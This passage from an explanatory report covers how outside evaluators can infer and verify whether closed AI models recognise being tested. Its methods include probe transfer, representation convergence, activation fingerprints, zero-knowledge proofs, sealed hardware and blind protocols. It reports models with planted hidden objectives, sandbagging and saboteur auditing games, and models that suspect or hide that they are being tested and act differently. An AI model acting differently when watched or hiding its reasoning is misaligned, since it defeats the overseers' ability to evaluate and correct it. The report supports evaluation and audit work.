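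The last experiment tested whether the receiving model could use the rotated activations. The German model read a sentence asking for the capital of one country, and the researchers replaced its activations at the country's name with rotated ones from the English model reading about a different country. This made the German model more likely to answer with the second country's capital in 85% of cases. Activations from the German model itself did so in 98% of cases, and random ones in about 50%. The measure is lenient, since the second capital only had to become more likely, not be the model's top choice. But the researchers had fitted the rotation to whole sentences and never adjusted it for this task.

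The common cause here is presumably the world that both sets of documents describe, along with features common to human languages, since it can't be a shared set of documents. This helps an evaluator who doesn't know what text a closed model learned from, at least for widely discussed subjects. But the largest models in the study had only about 1.5 billion parameters, and the activation experiment covered simple facts, not a model's own situation.

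### Probes that agree on labels but not on scores

Two models can each have an excellent probe for a property without the probes measuring the same thing. *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (Cadile, 2025) trained probes on three models to detect a willingness to drop a task in order to help someone in distress. At its best layer, each model's probe had an AUROC of at least 0.996 on held-out texts. Cadile then checked whether the probes gave similar scores to 12 texts written by one of the models, Phi-3. The Phi-3 probe's scores had a correlation of 0.71 with human ratings of the texts. The cross-model correlations were −0.06 for Qwen's probe and 0.18 for the probe of Dolphin, a version of Llama without safety training.

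Cadile attributes the probes' disagreement to unaligned coordinates. But the three models' vectors have 3,072, 3,584 and 4,096 entries, so a probe trained on one model can't take another's activations as input. Each probe must have been applied to its own model, so differences in coordinates would not matter. The probes might instead disagree because they learned different features of the training texts. That would be a more serious problem for inferring one model's states from another's, because the premise that the readable model "has the state" would then depend on which feature its probe detected.

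Twelve texts are too few to establish this. The 95% confidence intervals for the two correlations reach about 0.53 and 0.68, so the probes may agree fairly well. The experiment is mainly a reason to compare probes on new texts before concluding from their accuracy that two models share a state.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis and later tests

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the broadest claim about similarity between models' representations. It holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even if some learn from text and others from images. If this were true without qualification, an evaluator could infer a great deal about any advanced model from any other.

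In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that part of the evidence for the hypothesis was an artifact of model size. Longer vectors raise similarity scores like CKA even between unrelated sets of vectors, and deeper models have more pairs of layers to search for the best match. The researchers shuffled the data many times to see what scores arise by chance, then rescaled the real scores so that chance counted as zero. This correction reduced the correlation between image-language CKA scores and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45.

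A different measure, which counts how many of each example's ten nearest neighbors are the same in both models, kept its trend, with a correlation of about 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which examples are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that even this agreement is coarse. The original test used 1,024 captioned pictures, so an example's ten nearest neighbors could be quite unlike it. With 15 million examples, a vision model might match a picture of a car to others in the same pose, while a language model matched its caption to others naming the same type of car. The share of neighbors common to both models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Agreement between two language models or two vision models stayed much more stable, which is encouraging for comparisons between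 language models.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) replied to the claim that only local structure converges. For each model, the researchers built a minimum spanning tree, which links all the examples into a single network with the smallest possible total distance. They then counted the links that two models' trees shared. After correction for chance, this overlap also grew with capability, but it grew much less when the lengths of the links had to match as well.

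These tests compared language models mainly with image or video models, so they don't measure how similar two language models are. They suggest that agreement about broad categories is easier to find than agreement about fine distinctions. An evaluator can therefore be more confident that a closed model shares open models' distinction between exam questions and casual chat than that it shares their distinction between "I am being tested" and "this text looks like an exam."

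### States that come from late training

After training a model on a large body of text, its developer trains it further to make it a useful assistant, often on data that nobody outside the company sees. If this later training creates an internal state, the earlier training that the model shares with others gives no reason to expect the same state in a model that lacked the later training. The models with planted states used in auditing games are extreme examples. The version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit its graders' mistakes presumably represented most text much as the ordinary version did, but only the altered version had the hidden objective. An evaluator who examined the ordinary version's internal states and reasoned from the two models' shared training would have wrongly concluded that the altered version had no such objective.

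High overall similarity would not have protected her. A similarity score averages over everything in the activations, so two models could score as very similar yet differ entirely in a small part that matters, like the word directions that influenced a model's reports in Gurnee and colleagues' experiments.

Evaluation awareness probably depends on both pretraining and late training. Descriptions of AI safety tests are common in public text, so many models can probably recognize one, as Heidari and colleagues' results for six open models suggest. But late training can affect how readily a model suspects that it is being tested, whether it says so, and whether it acts differently as a result. Even consecutive models from one developer can differ a lot, as Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 did when the UK AI Security Institute asked them about tests.

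Open models therefore provide stronger evidence that a closed model has an ordinary ability than that it lacks a dangerous state. If open models show no sign of hiding suspicions that they are being tested, that is only weak evidence about a closed model whose developer may have penalized talk of being tested.

### Testing the inference

Researchers could measure how often the inference succeeds by taking each model whose internals they can read and treating it, in turn, as if it were closed. They would use the other models to predict whether it represents tests as tests, then check its internals. Bakker and Louizos rotated models in this way to test probes, but the same design works for beliefs about a state.

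The number of independent cases will be small. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) examined probes for test awareness in 11 open models, a large sample by the standards of this field. If predictions proved right for 11 out of 11 independent models, we could be 95% confident that the true success rate was at least 76%. But the 11 models come from three families. If models in the same family always succeed or fail together, there are only three independent cases, and that lower bound falls to 37%. As the title indicates, the depth at which the signal appears also changes with model size, so a study that read every model at the same layer could mistake a shift in depth for the absence of a signal.

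Researchers could isolate the effect of late training by training several assistants from one base model, rewarding some for mentioning tests and penalizing others for it. If a probe or a prediction from the base model holds for all of them, undisclosed late training is less likely to invalidate an inference about a closed model. Anyone can already use the published copies of OLMo from each training stage to check whether a state is present before late training begins. A state that appears that early in several unrelated model families is the best candidate to infer in a closed model, though late training could still weaken it.

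An evaluator with output access can also test a prediction on the closed model. She could find wordings that raise or lower the "test" signal in several open models, write down their order by signal strength, and then check whether the closed model's behavior changes in the same order. If it doesn't, that would count against the inference, provided the signal is known to affect behavior in the open models. A match would be weaker evidence, because the closed model might respond to the same wordings through different internal states. Koepke and colleagues cite work in which models behaved alike although their representations did not match.

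The most direct test needs the developer's help. The evaluator would send a frozen probe and a list of anchors, and the developer would run both on the target and return the scores. The evaluator should include some prompts that openly announce a test, which serve as known positive cases for checking whether the probe transfers. The math probes failed to transfer to GPT-OSS-20B.

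## Relying on measurements taken by the developer

When only the developer can record a model's activations, an outside evaluator has to decide whether to believe the numbers the developer reports. For example, outsiders can't repeat the measurements behind Anthropic's figures for unstated awareness in Claude Mythos Preview. An evaluator would have the same problem if she sent a developer a frozen probe and got back a list of scores.

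Suppose the developer reports that the probe flagged 12% of 1,000 transcripts. To conclude anything about the model's suspicions, she has to believe three things:

- Identity: the developer measured the model it claims to have measured.
- Execution: the probe returned these scores when the developer ran it on these transcripts.
- Meaning: a high score shows that the model suspects a test.

A mathematical proof about a calculation can establish identity and execution, because both concern which calculation the computer carried out. It cannot establish meaning, which is about what the result represents.

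### Identity

An evaluator who can query two services can test whether the same model is behind both. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed such a test for customers who suspect that a company serves an altered version of an open model. The customer sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted reference copy. She then counts the matching tokens $k$ in each pair of answers and computes

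$$\text{distance} = \overline{k}(\text{ref}, \text{ref}) + \overline{k}(\text{service}, \text{service}) - 2\,\overline{k}(\text{ref}, \text{service})$$

where each $\overline{k}$ is an average over pairs. Suppose the reference answers "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", and the service answers "a dog sat" and "a dog ran". Two answers from the same source match in 2 positions, while answers from different sources match in 0.5 on average, so the distance is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. To see whether chance could explain a distance, she can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and count how often the shuffled sets are as far apart.

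With ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models, and it flagged 11 of the endpoints. Each audit cost less than $1. At the 5% false-alarm rate they used in simulations, the test would wrongly flag one or two of 31 unaltered endpoints by chance.

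The test detected further training of a Llama model more than half the time after only one pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test used Wikipedia text. But it can miss other changes. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, it always detected weights compressed to 4 bits but detected one form of 8-bit compression only 7% of the time, barely above the false-alarm rate.

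For a closed model, the evaluator has no trusted copy to compare with. She can compare the public service with its own earlier answers, or with answers that the developer says came from the measured model. But the developer could take those answers from one model and the activations from another. *Trust from afar* (2026) concludes that no statistical test can by itself rule out a switch of models at audit time. In its experiments with GPT-2, detection depended more on the choice of queries than on how the provider had altered the model. A provider that switched models could pass a test made of repeated tokens, but a single query from a more varied set was enough to detect the switch.

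### Execution

#### Activation fingerprints

A developer can record a compact fingerprint of a model's activations as it runs, and someone else can check the fingerprint later by running the same model on the same text. *TOPLOC* (2025) introduced one such method, which stores the positions and values of the 128 largest entries in the final hidden layer, according to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025).

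The fingerprints will rarely match exactly, even if everyone is honest. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the hardware and how busy it is. The checker therefore has to distinguish differences caused by rounding from those caused by a different model.

Karvonen and colleagues' own method, Activation-DiFR, does this with a random projection. The developer and the checker use a shared random seed to generate the same matrix $P$, which shortens an activation vector while roughly preserving distances. The developer sends $f = Pa$. The checker computes $\hat f = P\hat a$ from her own run and measures the distance between $f$ and $\hat f$.

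For example, let $P$ be the matrix with rows (½, ½, ½, ½) and (½, −½, ½, −½), which turns four numbers into two. The activation (3, 1, 2, 0) has the fingerprint (3, 2). A rerun that gives (3.1, 1, 2, 0) has the fingerprint (3.05, 2.05), which is about 0.07 from the original. A different model that gives (2, 2, 1, 1) has the fingerprint (3, 0), which is 2 from the original.

Activation-DiFR distinguished models from copies with 4-bit weights almost perfectly (an AUC above 0.999) using two output tokens. It needed 25% to 75% less data than earlier fingerprints. In one of the hardest cases, where the two parties used different hardware, it needed 7.25 bytes per token, compared with 32 for TOPLOC. A full vector of 4,096 numbers would take about 8,000 bytes at two bytes per number.

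Someone other than the developer must hold the weights to check a fingerprint, and anyone who can rerun the model can also recompute the probe's score. Fingerprints are therefore most useful for spot checks, where a trusted body reruns a small random sample of transcripts. If the developer falsified 5% of the readings, checking 59 transcripts would give a 95% chance of catching at least one false reading.

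Karvonen and colleagues also point out that fingerprints show only that certain activations match a certain text. A provider could write the text itself, run the model on it and pass the check. This is a problem if the developer claims that the model wrote the transcripts during a test, but not if the evaluator supplied the transcripts and wants to know how the model represents them.

A companion method, Token-DiFR, checks that the model wrote the text. To choose a token, the software adds a random number to each token's score and picks the highest total, so two parties with the same seed should almost always pick the same token. Suppose the checker's totals are 2.4 for "no", 2.3 for "yes" and −3 for "maybe". Rounding could explain a "yes" in the developer's transcript, because its total is only 0.1 below the highest, but a "maybe" would be suspicious, because its total is 5.4 below. Token-DiFR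 needed about 300 tokens to detect 4-bit weights.

#### A zero-knowledge proof for one layer

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a developer could use one to prove how it computed a reading while keeping the weights secret. The proof relies on commitments. A commitment is a short string that is computed from some data but does not reveal it, and the developer cannot later find different data that produces the same string.

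Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, proves a language model's computation one layer at a time. In simplified form, the proof for layer $\ell$ works like this:

1. The developer publishes a commitment $c_W$ to all the model's weights.
2. It runs the model and publishes commitments $c_{\ell-1}$ and $c_\ell$ to the activations that enter and leave the layer.
3. It writes the layer's computation as a long list of equations. Functions that have no simple equation, such as softmax, become tables with 65,536 entries.
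4. It produces a proof that it knows weights $W_\ell$ and activations $h_{\ell-1}$ and $h_\ell$ that match the published commitments and satisfy $h_\ell = f_\ell(h_{\ell-1}; W_\ell)$, where $f_\ell$ is the layer's computation.
5. The evaluator checks the proof against the three commitments. She never sees the weights or the activations.

The check is quick because the proof system encodes the equations as polynomials and tests them at a random point. Two different polynomials of limited degree can agree at only a limited number of points, so a false claim would almost certainly fail. To cover the whole model, the evaluator checks that each layer's output commitment is the next layer's input commitment. Wang calculates that a false proof for a 32-layer model would pass with probability at most about $3 \times 10^{-37}$.

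Wang's system proves a model's outputs, but extending it to probe readings looks simple. The developer would also prove that $w \cdot h_\ell + b$ equals the reported score, where $w$ and $b$ are the probe's published weights and bias. If the probe reads layer 20, the developer can skip the proofs for later layers unless the claim also concerns what the model wrote.

The main obstacle is the cost of producing proofs. The table gives Wang's times for one complete layer.

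| Numbers per activation vector | Time to prove one layer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 39.5 seconds | measured on a CPU |
| 128 | 94.2 seconds | measured on a CPU |
| 768 (small GPT-2) | about 68 seconds | projected for a GPU |

At 256 numbers, proving a whole layer needed more than the computer's 64 GB of memory. Wang projects that proving all 12 layers of the small GPT-2 would take about 14 minutes on one GPU, or 2 minutes on twelve. The finished proofs would total about 83 kilobytes.

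Other systems have handled larger models. Karvonen and colleagues report that one took 986 seconds to prepare commitments and 803 seconds to produce a proof for a single pass through a Llama model with 13 billion parameters. Repeating both steps for each of 2,000 generated tokens would take about 41 days. Proving a probe reading on a finished transcript should take much less computation, because a model can process existing text in one pass. Developers might therefore be able to prove a few selected readings long before they could prove every answer.

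*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reduces the developer's work from minutes to milliseconds by checking only a sample of the computation. The developer commits to every activation. The evaluator then picks a random output number, asks for the numbers that fed into it, and checks the arithmetic using the committed weights. She picks one of those inputs at random and repeats the check until she reaches the prompt. She follows a whole path because a wrong model's inconsistencies tended to appear only in late layers, so a single random check would often miss them.

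In tests on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, several natural ways of cheating failed. But the guarantee covers only models that behave substantially differently from the committed one, so it might not cover a sister model that differs mainly in how readily it suspects tests. The method also reveals the weights and activations that the evaluator checks, so it isn't zero-knowledge.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that cryptographic schemes that certify properties such as a model's accuracy or fairness can fail when their assumptions do not hold.

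#### Sealed hardware

Confidential computing relies on special processors and so avoids the computation needed for proofs. These processors encrypt the memory they use, so even the computer's owner can't read it, and they issue a signed statement identifying the program that is running. The developer could load its weights into such a machine, the evaluator could load her probe and transcripts, and neither would see what the other had supplied.

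*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* (2026) proposes an audit system based on this hardware. Evaluators would send requests through a standard interface that returns analytical signals, such as probe scores, but never the weights. A further stage would control everything that leaves the machine. The paper describes the hardware as ready for production, but the interface still has to be built and tested.

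Limiting what leaves the machine is important because someone with enough probe scores could reconstruct an activation vector. Each score is one linear equation in the vector's entries, so 4,096 independent probes would fully reveal a vector of 4,096 numbers. One score for each of 1,000 transcripts reveals very little, so the system could allow an agreed probe while refusing thousands of new ones on the same text.

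These methods leave the evaluator relying on different things:

| Method | What she still has to trust |
|---|---|
| Comparing outputs | That the developer measured the same model that answered her queries |
| Activation fingerprints | Whoever holds the weights and reruns the model |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The cryptography, and that the committed model is the one in public use |
| Checking random activations | That cheating would disturb many activations |
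| Sealed hardware | The chip's maker and the chip's resistance to attack |

### Why a proof cannot establish meaning

Suppose the developer proves that a probe meant to detect whether the model thinks it is being tested returned a score of 3 on a transcript. The proof shows that the committed model computed some vector $a$ from the transcript and that $w \cdot a + b = 3$. It does not show that the probe detects what it is meant to. If the probe had instead learned to detect exam-like text, it could give a student's homework the same score, and the proof would still be valid. A proof for a random direction that represents nothing would also be valid.

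A developer can prove more than a single score. For example, it could prove that the probe's output matched the labels on 99% of 10,000 transcripts. But the proof would not show that the labels are correct. If somebody labeled every benchmark prompt "the model suspects a test", the proof would confirm that the probe agrees with those labels, not that the model had the suspicion. Proof can protect good evidence of a probe's validity from tampering, but that evidence has to come from another source.

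Proofs also cover only the results that a developer reports. Suppose the developer tries 20 combinations of probe, layer and threshold, each with an independent 5% chance of giving a misleadingly low figure. The chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. The developer could publish a misleading figure with a valid proof and not mention the other results.

### Protocols fixed in advance

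The remedy for selective reporting is to agree on the measurement before anyone knows the result. The parties can also check the probe's accuracy by mixing in models with planted states. A shared protocol might work as follows:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the target model's weights.
2. The developer and the evaluator agree on the probe, the layer and tokens it reads, the threshold for a flag, and the number of transcripts.
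3. A separate team trains copies of the model, some with a planted suspicion and some with harmless habits. It gives every copy and the target a code name.
4. The evaluator sends her transcripts.
5. The team taking the measurements runs the probe on all the models without knowing which is which. It returns every score, along with fingerprints or proofs for a random sample.
6. The training team reveals the code names, and the evaluator calculates the probe's hit and false-alarm rates.

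The weights have to be final before the transcripts arrive, or the developer could adapt the model to them. Luck and colleagues similarly require audit data to be independent of the model and its training data.

The rates then allow the evaluator to correct the reported figure. If the probe flags 12% of the target's transcripts, catches 60% of planted suspicions and raises false alarms on 4% of other transcripts, the estimated share with a real suspicion is

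$$\frac{0.12 - 0.04}{0.60 - 0.04} \approx 14\%.$$

If natural suspicions are harder to detect than planted ones and the true hit rate is only 30%, the estimate rises to 0.08/0.26, or about 31%. She should report the range of estimates.

Keeping the measurements blind would be difficult inside one company, because staff with access to the weights could compare each copy with the target. Sealed hardware would help, since the measuring team would see only code names and scores.

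Researchers have already carried out parts of this protocol. Both the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game and Anthropic's audit of planted saboteurs were blind and included harmless models, but they tested the auditors' overall judgment. The protocol would apply the same blind design to a fixed probe that the developer runs for an outsider.

### The debate over access

Many evaluators would prefer to take the measurements themselves. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, which combine access to the model with information and time.

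| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Outputs, raw written reasoning, versions without safety training | Minimal, such as the system prompt and excluded training topics | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Also token probabilities and fine-tuning on the evaluator's data | Also detailed descriptions of internal evaluation methods | At least 20 business days |
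| AL3 | Also full access to activations and gradients, and custom training objectives | Also full internal reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

Only AL3 would let an evaluator run her own probe on any layer. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers today but call AL3 more experimental.

The levels are designed to fit the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code (2025), developers commit to giving evaluation teams adequate access, "including, as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits". This commitment also covers independent external evaluators, except when the model is similar to one already judged safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator.

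The words "as appropriate" allow a developer to argue that a particular evaluation doesn't need activations, or that the security risk, which the Code also tells it to consider, is too great. But the Code forbids developers to store or analyze an outside evaluator's test inputs and outputs without her permission, which would help her keep transcripts secret for later audits. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's own power to request access to models would begin on August 2, 2026.

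Apollo Research and AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, argued in May 2026 that evaluators should get access to a model's activations by default whenever there is reason to suspect evaluation awareness. They also argued that if a developer's own evaluators steer a model to make it less aware of tests, outside evaluators should be able to do the same, unless the developer can show that this is unnecessary. They cite the gap between stated and unstated awareness in Mythos Preview as evidence.

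Developers worry about theft and leaks. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) list seven kinds of risk, including theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, stolen login details and access that continues after an audit ends. They consulted 39 experts in a project that Google supported. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who works for several companies might unintentionally carry one company's know-how to another.

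These are reasonable concerns about handing over weights, but weaker objections to letting an evaluator run a probe on the developer's own servers. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* points out that the cybersecurity industry has solved similar problems, and suggests secure rooms or software that analyzes a model's internals without letting anyone copy them. The Code asks developers to protect unreleased weights with confidential computing where appropriate, so some may need suitable hardware anyway.

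Verified measurements only partly replace direct access. A fixed protocol protects against selective reporting, but it prevents the evaluator from following up a surprising result. If the probe reads a layer where the signal is weak, she will learn only that it detected little. With direct access, she could try other layers and tokens, and test whether the probe reacts to exam-like text. Direct access therefore helps most with determining what the measurements mean, which proofs can't establish.

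*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance, according to how much an auditor must take on trust. At the lowest level, which the paper describes as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible, according to the paper.

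#### What outside evaluators received in 2026

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access (as in AL3) on a closed model. Access to written reasoning was improving, however. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an independent evaluation group, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. This access helps an evaluator detect only the suspicions that a model writes down.

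Evaluators also often had little time. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, although the Code considers 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. For Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo received one early version on January 24, 2026 and another two days later. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes the system card as saying that Apollo found no egregious misalignment but saw the model often state that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen reports that Apollo gave no formal assessment because these experiments would have taken a long time to develop.
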